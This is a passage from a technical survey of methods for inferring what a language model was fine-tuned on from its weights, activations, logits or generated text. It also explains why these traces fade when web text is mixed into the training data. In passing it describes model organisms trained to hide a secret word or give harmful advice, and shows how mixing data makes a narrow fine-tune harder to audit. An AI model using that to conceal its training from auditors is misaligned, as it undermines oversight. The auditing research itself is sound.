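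For Delta Activations, Xu and colleagues trained each model in a domain on a separate split, so the models have no training examples in common. But the splits can still share a format or style, and Rane's result suggests that this is enough to make models from one dataset easy to match.

The third model made little difference to domain accuracy, which was 41% for weights, 65% for activations and 63% for outputs. Adding models from the same datasets evidently doesn't help much, but adding datasets might, because the classifiers have very little variety to learn from. Holding out a medical dataset leaves only three others for medicine, and holding out a mathematics dataset leaves only two for mathematics.

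### Which domains get confused

With activations, the classifier did best on non-English text (five of six models identified correctly) and code (six of eight). It had most trouble separating medicine from narrative prose, labelling four of the eight medical models as narrative and three of the eight narrative models as medical. Rane suggests this is because both kinds of data are English prose, which may affect the model's internal statistics in similar ways.

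When the classifier used outputs, that confusion disappeared, and it labelled six medical and five narrative models correctly. The largest remaining confusion was between code and mathematics, which accounted for four of the 13 errors. Since activations and outputs led to different mistakes, a classifier that used both might do better than one that used either alone, but Rane doesn't report one.

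The output classifier's mistakes on medicine include PubMedQA, the dataset used to train every medical model in Xu and colleagues' main pools. The classifier's medical training examples came from the other three medical datasets, which include exam questions and patients' questions to doctors, and it failed to recognise a model trained on questions about research abstracts. Delta Activations might handle this better, since the two studies use different base models and features. Still, the failure is a reason to doubt that other medical models would fall near a cluster of PubMedQA models.

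### Why this is not a test of Delta Activations

Both studies use activations, but Delta Activations keep the whole vector, including its direction, while Rane keeps only three summaries for each layer: the length of the activation vector averaged over all tokens and prompts, the mean absolute value of that average vector's entries, and how much activations vary within a prompt. The 78 features describe how these summaries change from layer to layer.

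Suppose the average activation is (3, 4) for a medical model and (4, −3) for a narrative one. The vectors are perpendicular, so a method that used direction would separate them easily. But both have length 5 and a mean absolute value of 3.5, so the first two summaries are identical. This may be one reason the activation classifier confused medicine with narrative prose.

Rane also computes the summaries from the fine-tuned model's activations without first subtracting the base model's. If b is the base model's average activation and d is a small shift caused by fine-tuning, then

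|b + d| ≈ |b| + (b · d) / |b|

The length therefore reflects only the part of the shift that lies along b. If two domains shifted the activations in different directions, both perpendicular to b, the length would barely change in either case.

Even these limited features reach 61%, and features that keep the direction might do better. Computing Delta Activations for Rane's models and repeating the held-out-dataset test would show whether they do. Xu and colleagues' main pools can't be used for this, because holding out PubMedQA would leave no medical models to learn from.

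### Generated text and other LoRA ranks

Three of the output features require next-token probabilities, which many commercial interfaces don't provide. When Rane removed them, the classifier still got 23 of 36 models right, and only one prediction changed. With only the sentence encoder's 384 numbers, it got 22 right. An auditor could therefore use this method on a model that returns only text, given a labelled collection of fine-tunes from the same base model. The answers can also be short, since Rane cut each one off at 64 tokens.

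Public adapters vary in rank, so Rane trained ten more models, using one dataset from each domain at ranks 8 and 64. Classifiers trained only on rank-16 models fine-tuned on other datasets then predicted the domains of these ten models.

| Features | Correct at ranks 8 and 64 | Correct at rank 16, same five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 3 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Activations | 6 of 10 | 2 of 5 |
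| Outputs | 8 of 10 | 4 of 5 |

The output classifier gave each dataset the same label at all three ranks and mislabelled only PubMedQA. The weight classifier labelled all five rank-64 models as medical. A rank-64 adapter has more singular values than a rank-16 one, and its overall size can differ too, so the weight classifier was probably responding to rank rather than domain.

These numbers are too small for precise comparisons. Activations did better at the unfamiliar ranks than at the familiar one, which is probably luck. But the weight classifier's failure at rank 64 is systematic, and it would matter on a public hub. An auditor who uses weight features should at least compare adapters of the same rank.

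### The disagreement over generated text

Rane got 61% accuracy with the sentence encoder alone, while Xu and colleagues got poor clusters from the same encoder. Rane thinks that the text vectors contain information about the domain, but that other variation prevents clustering from revealing it.

A classifier can predict the domain correctly even when the models don't cluster by domain. Suppose each model's vector has two numbers, the first for how long its answers are and the second for its domain. Two medical models have the vectors (0, 1) and (10, 1), and two legal models have (0, 0) and (10, 0). The medical models are 10 apart, but each is 1 away from a legal model. The silhouette score for the domain labels is about −.45, and a clustering algorithm would group the models by length. A classifier trained on labelled examples could learn to use the second number and get every model right.

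But an example like this shows only that the two results can be consistent. It doesn't show that the explanation is correct. A direct test would apply both measures to the same vectors. If the silhouette score for Rane's text vectors were close to zero, as in Xu and colleagues' experiment, that would support the explanation. If it were high, the cause would have to be some other difference between the studies. Rane released the features for every model, so the calculation would be easy, but the paper doesn't include it.

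The prompts are a plausible alternative explanation. Xu and colleagues' standard set has five, while Rane averaged the answers to 200. If random variation is independent across answers, averaging 200 leaves one-fortieth as much variance as averaging five. Xu and colleagues' prompts also introduce a task without including one, and most replies in their demonstration were generic and repetitive. Rane's prompts, such as "Describe your morning routine," give the model something to write about, which may make the effects of its training easier to detect.

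Rane's domains may also be easier to tell apart because one of them is non-English text, but this can't explain much of the result. Even if the output classifier got all six non-English models right, it must also have got 17 of the other 30 right, or 57%.

The explanation is therefore still untested, and the difference in prompts could account for some or all of the gap. Rane found outputs about as informative as activations, but only when the activations were represented by norms and spreads, so the two papers don't conflict over whether Delta Activations are better than generated text.

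### One small base model

The study had one author, Rane, and a computing budget of 30 dollars, which explains much of its scale. All the models were fine-tuned with LoRA from one base model with 0.8 billion parameters, far smaller than the 7 to 9 billion in Xu and colleagues' main pools. The results may not hold for larger models or full fine-tuning. Rane dropped two more datasets, one in mathematics and one in Japanese, for practical reasons before using them with any classifier. The tests of text-only access, rank and new samples were not part of the original plan. Rane added them in response to reviewers, using the same scoring script.

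The domains are also far apart. Rane expects finer distinctions, such as those between medical sub-specialties, to be harder. Confusion between neighbouring subjects like medicine and biology might also be common, but the study includes no such pairs. Each model was trained on a single dataset, so the test doesn't cover models trained on several domains.

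## Describing an unknown domain in words

Classifiers and similarity searches can only return domains the auditor already has examples of. An auditor who has no labelled models, or whose list of domains may be incomplete, needs a method that can name a domain such as beekeeping without having seen it as a label.

Four methods try to describe an unknown domain by putting the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base into words. The Activation Difference Lens extracts tokens and short texts from activation differences. Diff Mining counts the tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely. Contrastive Decoding Diffing generates whole passages that resemble the training data. Diff Interpretation Tuning trains an adapter that makes a model describe how fine-tuning changed it.

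### Averaging activations over web text

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* introduces the Activation Difference Lens, which starts with much the same arithmetic as Delta Activations.

1. Collect 10,000 samples of ordinary web text.
2. Run the base model and the fine-tuned model on each sample, and record the activations of the first five tokens at the middle layer.
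3. At each position, subtract the base model's activation from the fine-tuned model's.
4. Average the differences over all the samples, keeping the five positions separate.

The result is five vectors δ_j, one for each position j. The texts are unrelated, so averaging removes most of what is specific to any one of them. If fine-tuning pushes the activations towards cookery regardless of what the model is reading, that push remains in the average.

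To describe an unknown domain, an investigator has to work out what these vectors mean. Minder and colleagues do this with three existing techniques: the Logit Lens, Patchscope and steering.

One example is a version of Gemma 3 1B fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes. The training set was 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each, which presented advice such as baking at 450 degrees as established fact.

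### Logit Lens, Patchscope and steering

The Logit Lens treats δ_j as the model's final activation. It applies the final normalisation step and the output matrix to get a logit for every token in the vocabulary, then lists the tokens with the highest logits. This takes almost no computation, but a vector from the middle layer would normally pass through half the network before reaching the output matrix. The later layers may represent the same information differently, so the Logit Lens can miss it.

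Patchscope uses those later layers to interpret the vector. The investigator gives the fine-tuned model a prompt that repeats several words and ends with a question mark:

man → man, 1135 → 1135, hello → hello, ?

The pattern makes the model likely to repeat whatever is in the last position. The investigator replaces the question mark's activation at the middle layer with a multiple of δ_j and runs the remaining layers as usual. If δ_j resembles the activation for "cake", the model should predict "cake" as the next token.

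The words in the prompt can affect the predictions, so Minder and colleagues use three different prompts and keep only tokens that rank in the top 16,384 for all three. The size of the multiple also matters, so they rescale δ_j to the typical length of an activation, try 30 multiples from 0.5 to 200, and have a language model choose the one that produces the most coherent set of tokens. This choice is fairly noisy, and different language models often chose different multiples for the same vector.

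Steering changes the fine-tuned model's text by adding a multiple of the vector δ_j to the middle-layer activation at every position while the model answers ordinary prompts. This exaggerates the effect of fine-tuning, but too large a multiple produces nonsense. Minder and colleagues therefore search for the largest multiple at which at least eight of ten sample answers remain coherent.

For the cake model, Patchscope's top token is "Culinary", with a probability of 0.52. The second, at 0.40, is a Korean word for "you", which seems to be noise. Next come "masterful", "culinary" again, and the Korean words for art and science. These tokens suggest cookery in general, but the steered text identifies cakes. When the investigators asked the steered model for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began with a heading about a cake-baking method.

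### The test on 33 models

Minder and colleagues tested the lens on 33 "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately trained to have a known property. The organisms were built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

| What the training data contained | Number of models |
|---|---|
| Synthetic documents about one of five sets of false facts | 20 |
| Harmful advice on medicine, extreme sports or finance | 6 |
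| A guessing game in which the model must hide a secret word | 6 |
| Number sequences that pass on a fondness for cats | 1 |

A language model judged whether each of the top 20 Patchscope tokens was relevant to the training objective, using a description of the objective and a list of common tokens from the training data. A token counted as relevant only if the judge accepted it in all three runs. Between 20% and 80% of the tokens were relevant, depending on the fine-tuned model.

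These percentages are for each model's best position out of five, which an auditor would not know in advance. They also depend on the judge, since the two other language models that the researchers tried accepted fewer tokens. But all three judges found many more relevant tokens for the activation differences than for either model's average activations alone, so a lenient judge can't explain the benefit of the subtraction.

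The main test was whether an investigator agent based on GPT-5 could use this information to identify what a model had been trained on. The agent received the top 20 tokens from both the Logit Lens and Patchscope at all five positions, along with a steered and an unsteered answer to each of 20 prompts. It could also send a limited number of its own prompts, each to both the base and the fine-tuned model. It had no hints about the subject and had to finish with a written description of the training objective.

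For comparison, other agents received only ordinary answers to the same 20 prompts and could send up to 50 queries. Each type of agent examined every model five times, and the researchers averaged the grades.

A separate language model graded the descriptions from 1 to 5, with different criteria for each kind of training. For the models trained on false facts, an agent had to name the core topic to get a 2 and mention specific facts to get more. For the models trained on harmful advice, an agent had to identify either the subject or that the advice was bad to get a 2. Higher grades required both, along with details of the data and the wider misbehaviour it caused. For the guessing game, anything roughly related to the secret word earned a 2, and a 5 required the word itself and the format of the game.

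| What the agent had | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|
| Activation readings, no queries | 82% | 24% |
| Activation readings, 5 queries | 91% | 30% |
| Ordinary answers, 50 queries | 39% | 1% |

The readings helped far more than extra queries. An agent with the readings and no queries identified the broad objective about twice as often as an agent with 50 queries and no readings. The main exception was the guessing game, where agents without readings did well because the models' responses openly mention the game.

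The 91% figure only approximates how often agents identified the domain, because some models could score a 2 even if the agent didn't identify it. Only three of the 33 models scored below 2, so even if all three were among the 20 trained on false facts, agents typically found the right topic for at least 17 of those 20, or 85%.

The figures for detailed identification are less certain. The 1% can't be a share of the 33 models, because one model would be 3%. It may be a share of the 165 individual runs, which would mean only one or two successes. The paper's claim that the readings made agents over 30 times better at identifying details depends on this small number. The absolute rate is probably more useful to an auditor. Even with the readings, agents got the details mostly right for fewer than a third of the models.

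The advantage doesn't depend on one agent or grader. Agents based on Gemini 2.5 Pro performed about as well as those based on GPT-5, and three graders largely agreed. Agents based on a weaker GPT-5 model that doesn't reason before answering got at least a 2 for 97% of models in a single run when they had readings and five queries. Without readings, they did so for only 12%, even with 50 queries.

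An auditor may not know which version of a base model a developer started from. Minder and colleagues tested the effect of using the wrong version by comparing ten of the models trained on false facts with pretrained models instead of the chat models they were built on. The difference then included all of the chat training as well as the false facts. The readings were somewhat weaker, but the agents' grades did not change significantly. An auditor who uses the wrong version may therefore still identify a very narrow specialism, but could easily miss a weaker one.

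All these results come from very narrow fine-tuning, and the lens finds much less when developers mix in unrelated data.

### Diff Mining: counting boosted tokens

When Minder and colleagues tried other layers, steering worked best at the middle layers, but they found more relevant tokens at deeper layers, and the most at the last. This suggests that an investigator who only wants tokens could skip the activations and compare the models' logits directly, as Diff Mining does.

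Kocher and colleagues compute the difference for every token v in the vocabulary after each stretch of text x:

Δ_v(x) = ℓ_v^ft(x) − ℓ_v^base(x)

Here ℓ_v is the logit for v. The basic algorithm then has three steps.

1. Run both models on N samples of general web text and compute Δ at the first T positions of each.
2. At every position, record the K tokens with the largest positive differences.
3. Count how often each token was recorded, and keep the K tokens with the highest counts.

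Suppose the vocabulary has five tokens, the investigator examines three positions, and K is 2. The logit differences might be:

| Position | cake | oven | code | river | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 9.0 | −0.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 1.9 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0.0 |

The two largest differences are for "river" and "cake" at position 1, and for "cake" and "oven" at positions 2 and 3. The counts are therefore 3 for "cake", 2 for "oven", 1 for "river" and 0 for the others. With K set to 2, the final list is "cake" and "oven".

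Ranking tokens by their average difference would instead put "river" first, at 2.7 compared with about 2.1 for "cake", because of one unusual position. Counting gives each position at most one vote. Kocher and colleagues also tried ranking tokens by the mean or median difference and got noisy results or none at all.

The recommended settings are 1,000 samples, 30 positions per sample and a K of 100, so the two models are compared at 30,000 positions. In tests on one cake model, results were good with at least a few hundred samples, about ten positions per sample and a K of 100 or more. A typical vocabulary has over 100,000 tokens, so a K of 100 selects fewer than one in a thousand of them at each position.

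The shifts behind these counts can be very consistent. In a cake model based on Qwen3 1.7B, fine-tuning raised the logit of "cake" at 29,862 of the 30,000 positions, by an average of 2.94. An increase of 2.94 makes "cake" about 19 times as likely relative to a token whose logit stayed the same. The logit of "Applied", a less relevant word, also rose at 20,179 positions, about two thirds of the total, by an average of 0.67. A positive difference alone is therefore weak evidence.

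The resulting lists still need interpretation. For one cake model, the top tokens include "Technique", "professionalism", "Precision" and "Frozen", which suggest a professional manual more than cakes. The lists for some other models are easier to interpret. "Cats", "cat" and "kitten" are near the top for the model trained on number sequences. For a model trained to play an enthusiastic mathematician, most of the top tokens are words for mathematics in several languages.

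A list of top tokens can also reflect a style instead of a subject. Kocher and colleagues applied the method to a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a model that works through problems step by step. The top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe" and "Okay". An auditor could reasonably infer from these that the model had learned to write out its reasoning, but not which subjects that reasoning covered.

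Kocher and colleagues used the same kind of agent as Minder and colleagues and found that Diff Mining produced more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and led to better descriptions. But they used only cake models built on Qwen3 1.7B, and compared Diff Mining only with the weakest version of the Activation Difference Lens, which uses the Logit Lens. Patchscope generally finds more relevant tokens than the Logit Lens, and steering adds information that neither provides, so it's unclear how Diff Mining would compare with the full method.

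### Separating several topics

A single list of tokens is harder to interpret when a model has learned from several kinds of data, because the list mixes tokens from each. Kocher and colleagues separate them with non-negative matrix factorisation, a technique also used to find topics in collections of documents.

The investigator builds a matrix M with one row for each position in the text and one column for each token. Each row contains the K largest positive logit differences at that position and zeros everywhere else. The algorithm then looks for two smaller matrices whose product is close to M:

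M ≈ WH

No entry in W or H can be negative. Each row of H is a topic, which gives a weight to every token, and each row of W records how strongly the topics appear at one position. For example, M might be:

| Position | cake | oven | code | script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Two topics are enough to reproduce it exactly. The baking topic has the weights (2, 1, 0, 0) and the coding topic has the weights (0, 0, 3, 3). Position 1 contains the baking topic once, position 2 contains it twice, and position 3 contains only the coding topic. Simple counting would have put all four tokens in one list.

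The separation depends on the topics varying between positions. If fine-tuning raised "cake" and "code" together everywhere, the algorithm would have no basis for putting them in different topics. The investigator also has to choose the number of topics in advance.

Kocher and colleagues tested this on a model trained on false facts about both cake baking and comments in Python code. They asked for five topics.

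| Topic | Some of its highest-weighted tokens | Likely source |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Cake", "culinary", "Bakery", the Chinese word for baking | Cake documents |
| 2 | "Track", "cript", "Script", "Code", "guard" | Coding documents |
| 3 | "ANY", "ATERIAL", "ENTION" | Headings in capital letters |
| 4 | "oration", "igation", "ulação" | Lower-case word endings |
| 5 | Assorted words | Shared capitalisation and leading space |

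The first two topics match the two subjects, but the coding topic is much less clear than the baking one. "Guard" makes sense only to someone who knows that the training documents mention fictional products such as "CodeGuard", and "Track" may come from tracking numbers there. An auditor could probably guess that the model had learned about programming, but not that the documents were about comments. "Cake" is also among the top ten tokens of topics 2, 3 and 4, so the topics are not fully separated.

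The other three topics come from the form of the text rather than from further subjects. This is one example, and the researchers could recognise the useful topics because they already knew the answer.

### Contrastive Decoding Diffing

Token lists and activation readings usually give a general subject, such as cookery. Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, try to recover what the training data contained about that subject. Their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, generates text while amplifying the difference between the two models.

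The investigator first removes the chat template, the fixed markers that separate the user's message from the model's answer. Without them, the model continues the text it is given instead of responding as a helpful assistant. The prompt is either empty or a single uninformative word ("The", "In", "A" or "It"). The base model can't predict much from such a prompt, so fine-tuning has more influence on what the fine-tuned model writes.

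At each step, both models compute probabilities for the next token, and the method combines them:

log p(v) = (1 + β) · log p_ft(v) − β · log p_base(v) + constant

The constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. With the default β of 1, a token's new probability is proportional to p_ft(v)² / p_base(v), so the method favours tokens that fine-tuning has made more likely.

Suppose the text so far is "Bake the cake at". The fine-tuned model gives "350" a probability of 0.4 and "450" a probability of 0.2, while the base model gives them 0.5 and 0.02. The fine-tuned model alone would produce "350" twice as often as "450". The combined score is 0.4² / 0.5 = 0.32 for "350" and 0.2² / 0.02 = 2 for "450", so the false temperature, "450", becomes about six times as likely as "350".

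The formula can also give high scores to tokens that hardly ever fit. If the fine-tuned model gave an odd token a probability of 0.001 and the base model gave it 0.000001, its score would be 1, higher than the score for "350". The method therefore rules out any token whose probability under the fine-tuned model is less than a tenth of the top token's. In this example the threshold is 0.04, which excludes the odd token.

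Brzozowski and colleagues generate ten passages of up to 300 tokens from each of the five openings. A language model then reads all 50 passages and writes a description of the training data.

### How much it recovered

They tested the method on the same 20 false-fact models that Minder and colleagues used, with the same settings for each. A grader scored each description from 1 to 5 three times, using stricter criteria than in the earlier test. A description that named only the domain scored at most 2. A 4 required two to four specific names, numbers or mechanisms from the false facts, and a 5 required at least five.

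Contrastive Decoding Diffing averaged 4 or more for 16 of the 20 models and recovered details such as drug names and vote counts exactly. The Activation Difference Lens averaged 2.42 over all 20 under the same criteria. Brzozowski and colleagues count their method as better on 19 models and describe the cake model built on Qwen3-32B as a failure for both. However, in their table the two methods also have identical scores for a Qwen3-1.7B model trained on false facts about Roman concrete.

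This gap matters less to an auditor who only wants to know the domain, because an average of 2.42 fits a method that usually identifies the subject and occasionally finds a detail. The exact details help with other tasks, such as working out which dataset a developer used or whether a model has learned something false.

Comparing with the base model helps more for the larger model, Qwen3-32B, than for Gemma-3-1B. When β is 0, the method samples text from the fine-tuned model without using the base model. For Gemma-3-1B, this averaged 3.71 over the five sets of facts, compared with 4.31 at the default setting, so most of the success with that model came from removing the chat template and using vague openings. For Qwen3-32B, the average was only 1.82 without the base model and 3.49 with it. Better settings raised its score to 4.36, but the researchers found them by trying many combinations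 on models whose training data they knew.

In a more realistic test, Brzozowski and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on four existing datasets of reasoning problems. They made one model for each dataset and one for all four together, then repeated this with training answers that included step-by-step reasoning, which gave ten models. A good description had to identify the kind of reasoning, the tasks, and the format of the questions and answers. For the combined models, it had to do this for all four datasets.

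| Training data | Contrastive Decoding Diffing | Activation Difference Lens |
|---|---|---|
| One dataset, answers only | 5 for all four models | 1 to 2 |
| Four datasets, answers only | 4 | 1 |
| One dataset, with reasoning | 3 to 5 | 1 to 2 |
| Four datasets, with reasoning | 5 | 2 |

The Activation Difference Lens's poor results are more worrying here than in the test on false facts, because in most cases it failed to identify even the domain. This suggests that its 91% success rate may not carry over to ordinary fine-tuning datasets. But all ten models come from one base model with about a billion parameters, and the datasets use rigid question templates, which Contrastive Decoding Diffing reproduces well. A medical model trained on varied conversations might be harder to identify.

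### A character from the training data

A fictional expert called Dr Elena Rodriguez, whom the researchers had not set out to find, kept appearing in the generated passages for all five sets of false facts. She was a cake researcher in one model's passages and the chair of a drug-approval committee in another's. The language model that wrote the training documents had apparently reused an invented character for unrelated subjects.

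Brzozowski and colleagues found her in 25% to 56% of the documents for four of the subjects. This is strong evidence that the method can recover incidental details of training data, which could help an auditor trace where a dataset came from.

The generated passages don't show how common a detail was in the training data. Dr Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5% of the cake documents but in 49% of the passages generated by the cake models. For Roman concrete, the mismatch was reversed, with 43% of the documents and 13.5% of the passages. An auditor shouldn't conclude that a name or claim was common in the training data because it keeps appearing in the output. Fluent passages can also contain details that were never in the data, and an auditor without the data has no direct way to tell which details are genuine.

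### Diff Interpretation Tuning

Goel and colleagues train the model itself to explain what changed. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, requires a collection of models fine-tuned from the same base model, each with a known change. Each model is paired with a question about its change and a correct answer in words.

The investigator then trains a single LoRA adapter to work with all of these models. If W₀ is the base model's weights, ΔW_i the weight difference of model i, q_i the question and y_i the correct answer, training looks for an adapter A that minimises the total of

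−log p(y_i | q_i, W₀ + ΔW_i + A)

Only the adapter, A, changes during this training. Suppose one model has learned about volcanoes and another about chess, and both get the same question about what they learned. A must produce "volcanoes" when added to the first model and "chess" when added to the second, so it can succeed only if its output depends on how each model's weights differ from the base model's. The investigator can later add A to an unfamiliar model from the same base and ask the same question.

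Like a classifier, this method needs labelled models, but its answers are free text. If the adapter learns a general way of reporting changes, it could name a domain not in its training collection. Goel and colleagues tested it in two proof-of-concept settings. In one, models reported hidden behaviours learned in fine-tuning, and in the other they summarised new knowledge. The descriptions were accurate in both settings, but neither tested whether the method can identify broad domains such as medicine and law.

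For an auditor, the main uncertainty is whether the adapter works on models outside its training collection. Investigators make the labelled models in that collection themselves, and real fine-tunes from a public hub may have changed in ways it doesn't cover. The adapter has learned to answer every question with a confident description, so it may give one even when it can't interpret the change. An investigator using Diff Mining might at least notice that a list of tokens makes no sense.

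### Access, cost and output

| Method | Access | Cost | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation Difference Lens | Activations from both models, and the ability to change them in the fine-tuned model | 10,000 short texts through both models, then a search for suitable multiples | Tokens and steered answers |
| Diff Mining | Next-token scores for the whole vocabulary, from both models | 30,000 positions through both models, with no text generation | One ranked list of tokens, or several grouped by topic |
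| Contrastive Decoding Diffing | The same scores at every step of generation, without the chat template | 50 passages of up to 300 tokens | Passages resembling the training data |
| Diff Interpretation Tuning | The fine-tuned model's weights | A labelled collection and one adapter for each base model, then very little for each new model | A written answer |

The Activation Difference Lens and Diff Interpretation Tuning cannot be used on a model behind a commercial interface. Diff Mining can use log-probabilities instead of logits, because converting logits to log-probabilities changes every token's difference at a given position by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. It would miss most of the differences if the interface returned only the top few tokens.

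Brzozowski and colleagues timed their method, Contrastive Decoding Diffing, and the Activation Difference Lens on the same hardware. For models with 1 to 2 billion parameters, their method took an average of 17 seconds and the lens took about 48 minutes. For the 32-billion-parameter model, they took 91 seconds and 63 minutes. Much of the Activation Difference Lens's time is spent having a language model judge different multiples, so an investigator who used only the Logit Lens would finish much sooner.

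Diff Mining and Contrastive Decoding Diffing have each been compared with the Activation Difference Lens, but not directly with each other. An auditor with full logits can run both, and they have different weaknesses. A Diff Mining token list such as "Technique", "Precision" and "Frozen" can be hard to interpret. A passage about cake baking generated by Contrastive Decoding Diffing is easy to understand, but it may include details that were rare in or absent from the training data. If the passages describe cake baking, and baking terms also rank highly across 30,000 positions of unrelated web text, the auditor has stronger evidence for naming the domain than either result provides alone.

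## Why the traces fade when training data are mixed

In its main test, the Activation Difference Lens usually revealed each model's general subject, but each model had been trained on very uniform data. Developers who want a specialised model to keep its other abilities may add general text to the training data. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* offers an explanation for why the traces are so easy to read, which implies that they should fade when the data are more varied.

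### A shortcut that training doesn't penalise

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on 40,000 documents about cakes. The model could learn to make "cake" and "oven" more likely in text about baking, or more likely in all text. Both rules fit the training documents equally well. The second rule fails only on other kinds of text, such as news reports or legal contracts, which the model never sees during fine-tuning.

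Minder and colleagues propose that narrowly fine-tuned models learn something like the second rule. All the training samples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject constantly, and it keeps doing so on unrelated web text. Consistent with this, they found readable traces as far as 128 tokens into a text, although later positions were generally less informative than the first few.

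Minder and colleagues describe this as a form of overfitting. The term usually means that a model has memorised its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same kind. Here, the bias would probably also help the model predict a new document about cakes, but would hurt its predictions on other subjects. That makes the problem closer to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what a model learned earlier. They draw this connection too.

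### Removing one direction

To test the explanation, Minder and colleagues removed the bias from fine-tuned models and measured whether their predictions got better or worse. They ran the base model and the fine-tuned model on the same text. At every token, they changed the fine-tuned model's middle-layer activation to

h̃ = h_ft − [(h_ft − h_base) · δ / |δ|²] δ

where δ is the average activation difference that the lens uses. This gives the activation the base model's value along the direction of δ and leaves everything perpendicular to δ alone. For example, if δ is (2, 0), the base activation is (1, 4) and the fine-tuned activation is (3, 5), the new activation is (1, 5). The first number comes from the base model and the second from the fine-tuned one.

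The rest of the fine-tuned model then runs as usual, and the researchers compare its loss with and without the change. Removing the bias raises the loss if the bias was helping the model predict the text, and lowers it if the bias was making its predictions worse. If the explanation is right, the loss should rise on the fine-tuning documents and fall on ordinary web text.

The test also needs a control, because replacing part of an activation could do damage whatever the direction. Minder and colleagues ran the base model on chat data and made each control direction by subtracting the activations at two random token positions. They averaged the results for 64 of these directions. Both activations come from the model's own computation, so their difference probably lies along directions the model uses. A randomly chosen direction would be a poor control because, in a space with thousands of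 dimensions, it may have almost no influence on the later layers, and replacing the part of an activation along it would then look harmless.

They tested three models, averaging over three sets of false facts for each. (The paper gives the size of the Llama model as 8 billion parameters in one place and 1 billion in another.)

| Model | Loss on fine-tuning documents after removing the bias | Loss on web text after removing the bias |
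|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Rises | Falls |
| Llama 3.2 | Rises | Falls |
| Gemma 3 1B | Rises | Rises slightly, about as much as with the control directions |

The rise on fine-tuning documents only weakly supports the explanation. Removing any direction that carries information about cakes should make cake documents harder to predict, even if the model used that direction only on such documents. The fall on web text, which two of the three models showed, is much stronger evidence because it shows that the bias was active on text where it made predictions worse.

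For Gemma, inserting the base model's values along the control directions also raised the loss noticeably. Minder and colleagues think fine-tuning changed this model's activations so much that doing this along any direction disrupts it. This would hide a small improvement from removing the bias, so the Gemma result on web text isn't evidence for or against the explanation. On the fine-tuning documents, removing the bias still raised the loss far more than the controls did.

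### Adding web text to the training data

If a model learns the constant bias because nothing penalises it, adding unrelated documents should discourage that bias. Minder and colleagues trained new versions of Qwen3 1.7B, Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on false facts about cake baking, a Kansas vote on abortion and the approval of a drug. They added between 4,000 and 80,000 samples of web text from C4 to the synthetic documents, giving ratios from 1:0.1 to 1:2. They always used 40,000 synthetic documents, so a weaker trace can't be due to the model having seen fewer of them.

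Even adding web text at a ratio of 1:0.1 made the traces much harder to read. The share of relevant tokens fell, and steering produced text that was less similar to the training data. Part of this drop in similarity may come from the measure itself, because adding web text makes the training data more varied. But at 1:2, the steering results were close to the baseline for all three models. For Qwen, some relevant tokens remained at every ratio.

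The sharp effect of adding a little web text suggests that the models learned to tell it apart from the synthetic documents, and that a few thousand counterexamples were enough to teach them when the new material applies. Dilution alone doesn't seem to explain so large an effect. Suppose "cake" makes up 1% of the tokens in the synthetic documents and 0.01% of those in web text, and that all documents have the same length. At a synthetic-to-web ratio of 1:0.1, "cake" makes up about 0.91% of the whole training set, so a model that couldn't tell the two kinds of document apart would still do best by predicting it about 90 times as often as web text warrants. Even at 1:2, the figure would be about 34 times. Minder and colleagues did not test this explanation directly, but they repeated the causal test on the mixed models and found that removing the weaker biases did less damage on the fine-tuning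 documents.

Agents given the lens's readings also stopped doing well. At a ratio of 1:1, none of them averaged a grade above 2 in any setting. Naming the core topic earns a 2, so some agents may still have recognised cake baking, but they no longer reliably identified anything beyond the topic and may often have missed the topic itself.

### What the models still learned

The traces could be weaker because the models learned less. Minder and colleagues checked this by scoring how far each model had accepted the false facts, averaged over three tests. In the first, the model chose between a true and a false statement. In the second, it answered open questions, and a language model judged which version of the facts the answers fitted. In the third, it read both versions and reasoned about which was more likely.

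Llama's trace fell to the baseline at a ratio of just 1:0.1, but its score on these tests also fell, so some of the fading could reflect weaker learning. Qwen and Gemma lost much less of what they had learned. They matter more to an auditor because they show that a model can keep most of what it learned from a narrow dataset while the evidence of that dataset becomes much harder to read.

Two other ways of reducing the bias worked less well. Training on fewer synthetic documents weakened both the trace and the model's acceptance of the false facts. Concept ablation, which suppresses chosen directions during fine-tuning, had only a limited effect.

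The result for smaller datasets contrasts with Xu and colleagues' finding that their clusters barely changed when the number of training examples varied from 100 to 10,000. The studies use different models and measures, and a trace too weak to put into words could still be clear enough to group similar models. It is unknown whether Delta Activations would remain clear if web text were added to the training data, because Xu and colleagues' mixtures combined two specialised datasets. They could well weaken for the same reason, since they are also an average shift on prompts unrelated to the domain.

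### Diff Mining on the same mixtures

Kocher and colleagues compared Diff Mining with the Activation Difference Lens on versions of Qwen3 1.7B trained on the cake documents mixed with other text, at ratios from 1:0 to 1:2. Diff Mining did better at every ratio, both in finding relevant tokens and in the descriptions agents produced. The cake model they used to choose the recommended settings was trained at 1:0.5, so the method doesn't need unusually pure training data.

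The comparison covers only cake models and the Logit Lens. It uses Qwen3 1.7B, which was a fairly easy test because relevant tokens never completely disappeared in Minder and colleagues' versions of it. Llama 3.2 1B, whose trace faded fastest, would have been a harder test.

Kocher and colleagues attribute Diff Mining's advantage over the lens to the tail of the distribution, meaning the many tokens to which a model assigns very low probability at a given point. Diff Mining can use small changes in these tokens' scores, while the lens needs a strong signal in the average activation.

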